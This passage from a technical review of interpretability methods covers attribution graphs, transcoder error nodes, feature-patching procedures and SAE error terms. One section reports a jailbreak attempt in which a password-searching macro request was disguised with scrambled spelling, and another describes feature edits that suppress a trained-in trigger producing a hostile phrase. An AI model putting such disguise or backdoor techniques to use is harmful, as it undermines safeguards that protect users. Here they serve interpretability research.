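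For example, suppose an output token gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.9, so the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.9} \approx 0.71$$

An error node near the start of a path lowers the replacement score for everything that follows, but it lowers the completeness score only through the nodes it feeds directly.

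Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", using transcoders with 10 million features.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Individual nodes are explained about equally well in graphs built with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, but 63% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes in the per-layer graph, compared with 39% in the cross-layer graph. Longer paths probably account for much of this difference. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features, 64% of the influence can be traced back to tokens along paths of two edges, but only 41% along paths of four. On a prompt about capital cities, paths averaged 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

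Shorter paths are not always more accurate. On the capitals prompt, the per-layer graph contains a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this path with features at layer 1 that write to many layers. If the original network strengthens the signal step by step, the cross-layer graph has the wrong causal structure despite its better score.

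The scores also depend on pruning. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes and count the others as error. In the graph for one acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A pruned graph can therefore score low because pruning removed many features, rather than because the transcoder missed them.

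Neither score measures what the fixed attention patterns leave unexplained. In one example, the prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. But it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The graph therefore omits the main step, even though no error node blocks the path.

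### A graph made mostly of error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a prompt in which a user asks Haiku for an Office macro to search for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refuses. Features related to refusal are active just before its answer, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated these features.

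They suggest the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This makes the method less useful for studying jailbreaks, which often rely on unusual text.

### Constrained patching

An edge in the graph describes a connection in the local replacement model. To test whether that connection also exists in the original network, the researchers change a feature there and measure the effect on later features and the output. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so they must choose a range of layers to edit.

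Their main method, constrained patching, takes the original MLP output from the clean run at every layer in the range and adds only the edited feature's change:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a_s' - a_s)\, d_s^{\ell}$$

The clean output $y^{\ell}$ contains the contributions of all the other features and the error term, so they all keep their clean values. At the first layer the feature writes to, this is the usual frozen-error edit. At later layers in the range, keeping the clean values also prevents the MLPs from responding to the edit. After the range, the original MLPs run on their new inputs, and both features and error terms can change. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

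The last layer of the range therefore determines how much of the network can respond to the edit. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". According to the graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond that promote parts of the acronym. Extending the range up to that point includes more of what the "Analytics" features write. Extending it further weakens the edit's effect on the output, because it also clamps the MLPs that would have passed the effect on. Ameisen and colleagues chose the last layer that gave the largest effect, so their results are better evidence that an effect exists than of its size.

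Many of these edits had the effects predicted from the graphs. When the researchers suppressed features that represent the final digit 6 in "36+59", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit did not change, as expected if the model computes it along a separate path.

#### Why direct edges almost always pass

Constrained patching can hardly contradict a direct edge. The edge weight is the dot product of what the source feature writes, after fixed attention has carried it between positions, and what the target feature reads. If the patching range ends at the target's layer, the test changes what the source writes, holds the MLPs in between constant, and measures what the target reads, which repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that agreement is guaranteed in this case and nearly guaranteed in others.

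In the example with outputs 6, 4 and 2, clamping the MLP would give 4, as the graph predicts, while a free run gives 2.

The later steps in a chain are the informative part of the test. Suppose the graph implies that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, but C and the word will weaken as predicted only if the original MLPs respond to the change in B as the transcoder does. Testing this requires ending the range early enough for those MLPs to run.

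### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets features within the range respond to the edit. The researchers change one feature, compute the new residual stream, encode it to get new coefficients at the next layer, decode those, and continue to the end of the range. They then insert the resulting stream into the original network and run it.

This captures knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but it computes them with the transcoder, so a small mistake at one layer changes the input to the next encoder, and the mistakes can accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing graphs because it makes a more precise change.

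In iterative patching, the error terms inside the range can't change in response to the edit. Recomputing them would require running the original MLPs, which the transcoder has replaced in that range, so the researcher can only keep the clean error terms or drop them.

| Procedure | Other features in the range | Error terms in the range | After the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained patching | Clean values | Clean values | Both respond |
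| Iterative patching | Respond | Cannot respond | Both respond |
| Edit in the local replacement model | Respond | Clean values | No end to the range |

### Counting one effect twice

It would be simpler to run the original network and add the feature's change at every layer the feature writes to, but this could count the change more than once, because the network may already pass it from one of those layers to the next.

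Suppose a feature writes 1 unit into the MLP output at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 3, and the layer 3 MLP produces that 0.5 by halving what layer 2 wrote. Deleting the feature should therefore lower the residual stream by 1.5. If the researcher subtracts 1 at layer 2 and lets the network run, the layer 3 MLP no longer produces the 0.5. Subtracting another 0.5 there lowers the stream by 2 in total. Constrained patching avoids removing the 0.5 twice by starting from layer 3's clean output of 0.5 and subtracting 0.5 once, for a total of 1.5.

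Editing layer 2 alone would also give 1.5 here, but it would fail if the layer 3 MLP computed its output from something else the feature represents, such as information already in the residual stream at layer 1.

#### Crosscoders

The problem is worse for crosscoders, which read the residual stream at many layers together and reconstruct all of them from one set of features. The stream carries its contents forward, so subtracting a feature's contribution at every layer removes the same information again and again. Researchers have three main options:

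- Subtract the feature's contribution at one layer and let the rest of the network run. This freezes the error term at that layer and recomputes all later ones, but the choice of layer is arbitrary.
- Subtract a fraction of the contribution at every layer. Dividing by the number of layers is a natural starting point, but nothing guarantees that it gives the right total.
- Search, using gradients, for small changes to all the layers after which the encoder gives the feature a coefficient of zero. This constrains the edited feature but leaves the other features and the error terms free to change.

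Each method could make a 33-million-parameter story-writing model ignore a tag it had been trained to respond to by repeating a hostile phrase. The first two methods needed tuning. The best multiple to subtract at a single layer was 2 for one feature and between 4 and 32 for another, depending on the layer. At all layers together, it was about 0.5 for the first feature and 2 for the second. The gradient search needed less tuning, but running it for more steps gave worse results. The search may find changes that stop the encoder from activating without removing what the feature represents.

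### How well the copy predicts the original

To test the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, using constrained patching over three layers, starting at the layer where the feature reads. They compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with how much the ablation changed those features' coefficients. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs combined a large influence with a small ablation effect or the reverse.

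The correlation is good evidence that the graphs pick out important connections, but it has two limitations. Some of the pairs have direct edges that the test was almost certain to confirm. The comparison also ignores signs, so it would count a success even if a feature strengthened a later feature that the graph implied it should weaken. A similar test of effects on the output didn't depend on connections between features. In that test, total influence predicted the effect of an ablation better than direct edge weights did, and both predicted it better than the size of the feature's coefficient.

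The comparison described earlier is a stricter test. The researchers applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original network at a single token position, by changing an upstream feature, adding a feature's encoder direction, or adding a random direction.

One layer after the disturbance, they found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. The two figures are consistent, since a predicted change of the right length with a cosine of 0.8 has an error of 0.4. At that layer, the copy gets the direction of the change mostly right, but its error is still substantial.

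Over further layers, the direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct clean activations better, were slightly less accurate on direction and considerably less accurate on size. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but it grew somewhat faster over several layers for the largest transcoders.

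#### What the frozen error terms contribute

For a given change in an MLP's input, let $\Delta y$ be the change in the MLP's output and $\Delta \hat{y}$ the change in the transcoder's prediction. The error term would have to change by

$$\Delta \varepsilon = \Delta y - \Delta \hat{y}$$

to keep the copy exact, and the local replacement model sets this change to zero. It doesn't matter how large the error term was in the clean run. A transcoder could reconstruct every clean activation perfectly and still respond to an edit differently from the MLP, in which case the graph would have no visible error nodes and would still predict the edit's effect wrongly. This may be why larger dictionaries didn't make the copy respond more accurately.

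The fixed normalization also creates a mismatch between the copy and the original network. Suppose a model divides the stream by its length, and a feature's value is the first coordinate of the result. If the stream is $(3, 0)$, the feature's value is 1. Editing the stream to $(3, 4)$ raises its length to 5, so the value falls to 0.6 in the original network. The copy still divides by 3, so the value there stays at 1. Fixed normalization could distort the size of the changes in this way, as the researchers suspect.

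Attention can't account for the mismatch in this test, because the researchers fixed the attention patterns in both models. It does matter when one compares a graph with a network that runs freely, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) suggests that how much it matters depends on the edit. For edits that replaced an entire activation with one from another prompt, freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect. But for edits along a direction trained to change the output, much of the effect outside the intended route passed through attention weights.

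### Changes in practice since 2025

Researchers outside Anthropic can now run these methods on open models with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free library that builds attribution graphs and edits their features. At release, it worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Version 0.5.0 lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B. According to Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts features and graphs, the library also supports TopK transcoders, and researchers can now generate graphs that trace attention as well.

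The library uses iterative patching by default, but also offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching, which blocks all knock-on effects. In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They multiplied the Texas features by −4, then took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland and set them to ten times their values there. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the edited features to take effect. Error terms in those six layers stayed at their clean values, while those in later layers could change in response to the edits. The model's top answer changed from Austin (probability 0.44) to Sacramento (0.30).

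The term "iterative patching" doesn't specify what happens to the error terms. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses the library, adds the decoded change in a feature to the output of the original MLP as the network runs. Later MLPs then compute their own responses, and the later error terms change with them. This differs from the version that Ameisen and colleagues describe, in which the transcoder computes the responses. Researchers who report an intervention should therefore say whether the original MLPs were running.

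The same paper shows why this matters with a test of whether Qwen-3 models plan a noun before choosing "a" or "an". On prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the researchers found features for "accountant" and ablated them or multiplied them by five. Ablation made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplication made it more likely. They then repeated the edits while freezing the model's other features. This time, ablation lowered the probability of "an" by less, and multiplication lowered it as often as it raised it. They concluded that the "accountant" features act partly through other features that promote "a" or "an".

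That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it. If a method freezes the other features by clamping whole MLP outputs, as constrained patching does, it also freezes the later error terms, so the missing effect could have passed through the features or the error terms. To tell which, a researcher would have to freeze the later features and let the error terms respond.

Newer open transcoders can score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These transcoders still leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained, so a graph can have few influential error nodes even when the error terms are large. The models and prompts differ from those Ameisen and colleagues used, and the scores don't measure how accurately the graphs predict the effects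 of edits.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) altered a single stored fact in a model's weights and built attribution graphs before and after the edit with the same transcoder. On prompts about the altered fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. On prompts about related, unaltered facts, neither changed much. The paper concluded that error nodes had absorbed the part of the computation that the transcoder no longer matched. Training the transcoder further on the altered model didn't restore the replacement score. Its larger drop fits the definitions of the two scores, since a large error node early on the main path reduces the replacement score much more than completeness.

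Error nodes also matter in models that generate images. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to a model with separate image and text streams. Error nodes supplied 30% of the input to the image features under study, while other features supplied 46%. For features in the text stream, other features supplied 84%. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists only tokens, active features and outputs as nodes. Without error nodes, the edges into a feature generally don't add up to its full input, and the graph doesn't show how much is missing.

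## Measurements of how error terms respond and what they carry

Li edited single features in two small Pythia models and recorded the next layer's activation, coefficients and error term before and after. These are the most direct measurements of how a later error term responds to an edit. Other researchers have studied what error terms contain by removing them or trying to predict them from the activation.

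### Which features switch on and off

Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering the residual streams of two neighboring layers, and one ReLU pair for comparison. At 512 token positions in ordinary text, Li scaled each active feature's coefficient in the earlier SAE to zero, half, or 0.9 of its value. Each edit added only the feature's change to the activation, so the error term at the edited layer stayed frozen. The original transformer layer then computed the next activation.

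Zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer's SAE in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Lowering a coefficient by just a tenth changed them in 19 to 25% of cases. Such small edits can matter because the highest-scoring inactive feature is usually just below the cutoff.

When a zero ablation changed the active set, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. The typical coefficient among them moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as its score because it jumped between zero and roughly the cutoff. In the ReLU pair, zeroing a feature also moved another feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

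### Selecting the features again

In Li's attribution graphs, unlike those of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge is the derivative of a score in the later SAE with respect to a coefficient in the earlier one, taken through the original transformer layer. The MLP and attention can therefore respond to the edit, to a first approximation.

The standard graph adds predicted changes only to the features that were active in the clean run and leaves all others at zero. Li's margin graph adds a predicted change to every feature's score, then reapplies the TopK rule. Suppose an SAE keeps the two largest of the scores 3.0, 1.2 and 1.1, and the derivatives predict changes of 0, −0.2 and +0.1. The new scores are 3.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The standard graph predicts the coefficients 3.0, 1.0 and 0, while the margin graph predicts 3.0, 0 and 1.2.

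To score a prediction, Li divided the length of its error by the length of the true change in the coefficients, so predicting no change scores 1. The medians for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M were:

| SAE pair | Coefficient scaled to | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK | half | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| ReLU | zero | 0.075 | 0.022 |

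Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the transformer layer responds linearly to the edit, so its remaining errors come from the layer's nonlinearity. These errors grow with the size of the edit. When Li zeroed all 16 active features of the TopK pair at once, the margin graph did slightly worse than the standard graph (0.670 against 0.631).

Running the layer again gives the new coefficients faster than either graph. For 48 edits at one position, it took 2.9 milliseconds on a GPU and gave exact answers, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

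### How far the error term moves

The change in a later activation is the sum of the decoded change in the coefficients and the change in the error term. In the TopK pairs, the decoded change was typically 1.41 to 1.82 times as long as the activation change, and the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.27 to 0.50. The change in the error term therefore cancelled the excess and added the part of the activation change that the features missed.

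These two figures determine how far the error term moved. If the decoded change is $r$ times as long as the activation change and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta e \rVert}{\lVert \Delta x \rVert} = \sqrt{1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta}$$

With values in the middle of Li's ranges, $r = 1.6$ and $\cos\theta = 0.4$, the ratio is about 1.5, so the error term changes by more than its activation does.

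The ReLU pair has no jumps, but its error term also responds strongly. The decoded change was typically 0.64 times as long as the activation change, with a cosine of 0.60, so the error term's change was about 0.8 times as long as the activation change. Along the direction of the activation change, the features accounted for a median of 38% of it and the error term for the other 62%. Yet the later SAE in this pair leaves 21.7% of the variance unexplained on ordinary text. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the change that an edit causes, so the unexplained share of variance is a poor predictor of how much of that change freezing the error term would remove.

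### Writing the coefficients back into the model

Li then tested whether better coefficients also predict the model's output better. Each prompt had a subject and a distracting noun that differed in number, such as "The author near the cabinets", and the metric was the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Li scaled each of the 16 active features at the last position of layer 3, wrote the predicted coefficients into layer 4, and ran the rest of the model with the layer 4 error term fixed at its clean-run value. Of 9,600 edits on 200 prompts, Li kept the 4,893 that changed the metric by at least 0.034.

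The table gives the average gap between the change each procedure produced and the change the edit itself caused.

| Coefficients at layer 4 | Error term at layer 4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, so no change | Clean run | 0.237 |
| Standard graph | Clean run | 0.146 |
| Standard graph, plus random features switched on | Clean run | 0.185 |
| Margin graph | Clean run | 0.285 |
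| Exact, from the edited run | Clean run | 0.269 |
| Exact, from the edited run | Edited run | 0 |

The margin graph's error was 1.95 times the standard graph's, so it failed the test Li had set in advance, which required a ratio below 0.8.

The frozen error term explains this failure better than mistakes in the coefficients do, because the exact coefficients did almost as badly. In the earlier TopK example, the true activation after the edit is $(1.02, 1.04)$. The margin graph correctly predicts that the second feature replaces the first, but with the error term frozen, the model receives $(0, 2.04)$. The standard graph wrongly predicts no change, yet the model receives $(1.02, 1.00)$, which is much closer to the true activation.

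The features that switched on caused most of the increase in error. When Li added only the margin graph's newly active features to the standard graph's coefficients, the error rose from 0.146 to 0.247. Switching on the same number of random features raised it less.

#### A direct comparison at one layer

The last two rows of the table use the same edit and later coefficients, and differ only in whether a later error term is frozen or recomputed. The zero in the last row is guaranteed because exact coefficients and the edited run's own error term add up to the edited run's activation. Li included that row to check the code and used a separate set of prompts for it.

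Freezing the error term gave results that differed from the edit's total effect by 0.269 on average, more than the average size of the effect itself (0.237). In this test, freezing the error term therefore predicted the output less accurately than assuming the edit did nothing. The median difference was also larger than the median effect (0.140 against 0.116), so a few extreme cases can't be the whole reason. Across all 9,600 edits, the means were 0.169 and 0.127.

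The test covers one pair of TopK SAEs on one task, with the error term frozen at a single layer and position. Only one transformer layer follows layer 4 in Pythia-70M, so the test can't show how the discrepancy would develop over more layers.

Li's two-layer predictions, mentioned earlier, include a second such comparison. When Li used the exact changes at layer 4 instead of predicted ones, the median error at layer 5 was still 0.996 with the decoded coefficients, compared with 0.029 with the whole activation. The two inputs differed only by the change in the error term at layer 4.

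### What Gemma's error terms contribute to verb agreement

Li's results show that error terms change, but not what they contain. In 2025, researchers investigated their contents by removing error terms from Gemma-2-2B as it processed sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". They used public SAEs and the circuit method of Marks and colleagues.

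In the circuit for this task, the highest-scoring error nodes were in the residual stream at the last token. They formed a chain through many consecutive layers that led to a feature at layer 18 representing a plural subject. The researchers suspected that these error terms contain partial results from which the model builds that feature. If the model computes a feature gradually over several layers, a single-layer SAE might not capture it as a feature until the computation is complete.

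In one experiment, replacing the last token's residual-stream error terms with their averages over many prompts reduced faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains, to 0.13. The error terms in the final two layers were not replaced and could still respond. With the other error terms still replaced, restoring about 25 selected features at layers 18 and 19 to their clean-run values brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.8. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 made little difference.

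We would expect this recovery if earlier error terms matter mainly because the model needs them to compute these features. If restoring the features had achieved nothing, that would have refuted this explanation. The recovery is weaker evidence in its favor, because features this late in the network may already encode whether the subject is plural. Copying them from the clean run would then supply that information regardless of what had prevented the model from computing them.

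At least two other explanations fit:

- The error terms may contain ordinary, complete features that the SAEs never learned, and later features may depend on them. The researchers found this hard to believe, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features in a very common grammatical task.
- Replacing the error terms may simply have damaged the model. An activation made from one prompt's features and an average error term is unlike anything the model normally computes, so later MLPs may process it badly.

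The damage explanation is incomplete. When the researchers inserted error terms from a prompt with the other kind of subject, the model shifted towards the other verb form, so the error terms contain information about the subject. Damage could still explain part of their contribution to the task.

Another result fits none of the explanations neatly. Once the researchers had restored the features, the model did better with the error terms removed entirely than with them averaged, even though removing them should take the model further from normal activations. With the error terms removed, it reached a faithfulness of 1.0 with 100 restored features at layers 16 to 19.

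Replacing the error terms in eight consecutive layers reduced faithfulness most at layers 11 to 18, where it fell to about 0.3. Replacing them in shorter stretches before layer 10 usually left faithfulness at 0.8 or more. Other parts of a model can compensate for a removed part, so these figures may understate how much the early error terms contribute.

#### The choice of prompts

All these figures come from the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model strongly favored the correct verb, scoring it more than 4 above the incorrect one. The researchers excluded the other prompts because faithfulness divides by the gap between the full model's score and that of an empty circuit. If that gap is close to zero, the result can be very large or negative, and a few such prompts can distort the average.

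This filter lowered the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. An average of 0.8 after restoring features could hide a similar split, and it may not apply to prompts on which the model is less certain.

### Error terms compared with random vectors

The suspicion that SAE reconstructions damage a model in some unusual way dates back to at least early 2024. An experiment that year replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of adding random vectors of the same length as the error terms. For residual-stream SAEs, the reconstructions changed the model's predicted probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. The gap remained when only one token position was changed, and shrinkage didn't explain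 it. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the gap between the effects of SAE errors and random vectors disappeared in two follow-up studies. Those studies replaced the random vectors with steps in the direction of the difference between two real activations. The gap had suggested that SAEs made mistakes in exactly the places that mattered most to the model, but the follow-up studies found a simpler explanation in the choice of comparison vectors.

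Random directions were probably too weak a baseline in the original comparison. A random direction in a space of several hundred dimensions lies mostly where real activations hardly vary, so later layers are probably not very sensitive to it. Error terms disturb the model about as much as ordinary differences between activations do. If the same holds for the change in an error term after an edit, freezing the error term would remove a change that later layers respond to.

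### How predictable the error terms are

Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error term a linear map can predict from the activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activations. They fitted a matrix on 150,000 of these to map each activation to its error term, then tested it on the rest.

The matrix explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error terms, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A separate linear formula predicted the squared length of the error term much better, explaining 70 to 95% of its variance. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are systematic.

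If an SAE shrinks its reconstructions, the error term is partly a scaled-down copy of the activation, which makes it predictable. The Gemma SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But the predicted error terms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so the matrix had learned more than shrinkage.

#### Two parts of the error

Engels and colleagues split each error term into a linear part, which the matrix predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the linear part got smaller as SAEs got wider, while the remainder stayed about the same size for a given number of active features. They infer that the linear part includes features that a larger SAE would learn, and that the remainder mostly doesn't.

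Their other tests gave mostly consistent results, but the differences were small. They trained one new SAE on the linear part and another on the remainder. The second left 59% of the variance in the remainder unexplained, compared with 54% for the first on the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing coefficients for the existing features reduced the total error by 3 to 5% and hardly changed the remainder.

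When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The remainder therefore matters for prediction, even though it seems to contain fewer undiscovered features.

Researchers could use this split to test the explanations for the Gemma-2-2B result by removing all the error terms as before, then restoring only the linear part or only the remainder. Recovery from the linear part would favor missing features as the explanation, while recovery only from the remainder would make damage more likely.

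#### Later findings

The predictability of the error depends on the SAE's training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller and less linearly predictable error terms than the general-purpose SAEs, as one would expect if they had learned some of the features that the general-purpose SAEs missed.

Shi and colleagues warn against taking the typical figure to mean that half of every error term is explained. Engels and colleagues averaged the share of variance explained in each coordinate, giving every coordinate equal weight. If a matrix perfectly predicts a coordinate with variance 1 and fails completely on one with variance 100, the average is 50%, but the matrix explains only about 1% of the total variance.

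Delisle and Tan found that in models with massive activations, less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error lay along the dominant direction. An edit whose effects lie in the other directions could therefore change the error term substantially, even if the SAE's overall error looks negligible.

### From predictability to response

Suppose a matrix $B$ predicts the error term well on ordinary text, so that $e \approx Bx$. An edit can separate things that always occur together in text, so this fit can't establish that changing the activation by $\Delta x$ will change the error term by about $B\,\Delta x$, although that may be true.

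In a toy example, a model's activations have two coordinates that are always equal, and an SAE reconstructs the first perfectly but has no feature for the second. The activation is $(t, t)$ and the error term is $(0, t)$. A formula that copies the activation's first coordinate into the second coordinate of the predicted error term is always correct on these activations. If an edit raises only the activation's first coordinate, to $t + 1$, the SAE reconstructs the new value, so the error term stays at $(0, t)$, but the formula predicts $(0, t + 1)$.

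The error term can change with the activation even when a linear fit is poor. For example, a JumpReLU SAE might have one feature with a threshold of 1, and activations spread evenly between 0 and 2. The error term equals the activation below the threshold and is zero above it. The best straight line slopes downwards and explains only 20% of the variance, yet below the threshold, raising the activation raises the error term by the same amount.

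Another result from Engels and colleagues is more relevant to an edit at an earlier layer. They tried to predict the residual-stream error term at one layer of Gemma-2-9B from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it: the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. These reconstructions predicted at most about 10% of the error, so most of the variation in a later error term has no simple linear connection to the features just before it. Much of that variation could come from the previous layer's error term, which the skip connection carries forward.

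This is compatible with Li's finding that error terms respond strongly to single features, because the two studies measured different things. Li compared the change in the error term with the change the edit caused in the activation, which can be small. Engels and colleagues looked at all the variation in the error term across ordinary text. One feature can account for little of that variation even when a large part of its own effect passes through the error term.

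### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that runs the same feature edit through a whole network twice, once with every later error term frozen and once with them recomputed, and changes nothing else. Li's comparison comes closest, but it covers only one later layer.

Most studies either freeze the error term or recompute it, but don't compare the two. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) zeroes one feature at a time in models trained on data from individual cells, recomputes all later layers, and compares their feature coefficients with those from a clean run. The method draws a connection when a later feature changes enough and moves in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. Some of these connections may pass through error terms at the layers in between, and a second run with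 those terms frozen would show which ones do.

Tests of attribution graphs compare frozen error terms with responsive ones, but they change other things too. *DifFRACT* checks its graphs by ablating features in the original image model, because an ablation inside the replacement model would match the graph by construction. Error terms, attention and normalization are fixed in the graph but can change in the original model, so a mismatch between the two doesn't show which of them is responsible. The perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues have a similar limitation.

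The missing experiment would need four runs for each prompt and edit, with attention and normalization free to respond in all of them:

| Run | Edited feature | Later error terms |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Old value | Clean run |
| Free | New value | Recomputed |
| Frozen | New value | Clean run |
| Error only | Old value | Copied from the free run |

Later features would respond in every run. Comparing the other three runs with the clean run would give the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects, in that order. As a check on the code, freezing the error terms without editing anything should reproduce the clean output exactly.

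To measure how much of the difference between the free and frozen runs comes from threshold crossings, a researcher could repeat the frozen run while allowing only the features active in the clean run to change. If most of the difference disappeared, threshold crossings would be the likely cause. Comparing ReLU and TopK SAEs trained on the same layers would provide a second check, since only the TopK SAEs have jumps.

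The experiment should also vary the number of frozen layers, from one to all of them, and the kind of activation, since frozen residual-stream errors block more routes than frozen MLP errors do. It would need no new training, because public SAEs already cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Li's measurements suggest that at the first layer after the edit, ReLU SAEs should usually make the frozen effect too small, while TopK SAEs should make it erratic and sometimes larger than the total effect.

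## Does freezing the error isolate the edited feature?

In Li's test, freezing one later error term changed the measured effect of an edit by more than the average size of the effect. Researchers can't tell from such a measurement which of the two results to report, because that depends on what it means to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Philosophers and statisticians have studied this question for decades, and the conditions they arrived at support freezing the error term at the edited layer and recomputing it at later layers, though both recommendations have weak points.

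### Ideal and fat-handed interventions

A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. The philosopher James Woodward based an account of causation on this difference in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The way matters because whatever changes X can also affect Y by another route. For example, giving patients an ineffective drug may help them recover because being treated encourages them.

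An intervention, in Woodward's sense, is a change that rules out such explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

1. I alone determines the value of X.
2. I has no effect on Y except through X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by another route also causes I.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

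For a feature edit, X is the coefficient, Y is the output metric, and I is the code that overwrites the coefficient. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that the prompt is the network's only outside input, so a given prompt and edit determine every activation. Overwriting the coefficient meets condition 1, and running the same prompt with and without the edit meets condition 3. Whether the edit meets conditions 2 and 4 depends on the error terms.

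Under Condition 4, the error term at the edited layer should keep its value because it isn't on the path from the coefficient to the output. Later error terms are on that path, so they should be allowed to change.

A fat-handed intervention changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. Dropping the error term from the edited run alone is clearly fat-handed, because it removes everything the SAE missed as well as the feature. Sometimes fat-handedness is unavoidable. A Mimosa's leaves fold when touched, and you can't make them fold without also changing the cells whose collapse produces the folding. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter treat this unavoidable fat-handedness as evidence that the cells' behavior is part of the plant's movement. They argue that this is the best explanation when experimenters can also change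 the movement through the cells and the cells through the movement.

Researchers need careful edits because they usually can't infer a feature's effect from ordinary text, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Their edits all kept the error term. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first on a statistical measure of association barely changed this, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing their results, but the pattern was general. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, while a linear fit to unedited prompts did so in only 17 to 35%.

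### The case for freezing at the edited layer

The argument for freezing can be written in four steps:

1. The researcher is making a claim about one feature.
2. An intervention on one variable should leave unchanged whatever that variable doesn't cause.
3. The feature doesn't cause the error term at its own layer.
4. The researcher should therefore freeze that error term.

Step 1 is ambiguous because "feature" can mean different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers use the word for any meaningful information they can extract from activations, without assuming that a distinct underlying variable exists. A claim about "the French feature" could be about one SAE direction and its coefficient, or about however the network represents French. Freezing the error isolates the SAE direction. But if shrinkage has left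 part of the network's representation of French in the error term, freezing preserves that part, even though the broader claim covers it.

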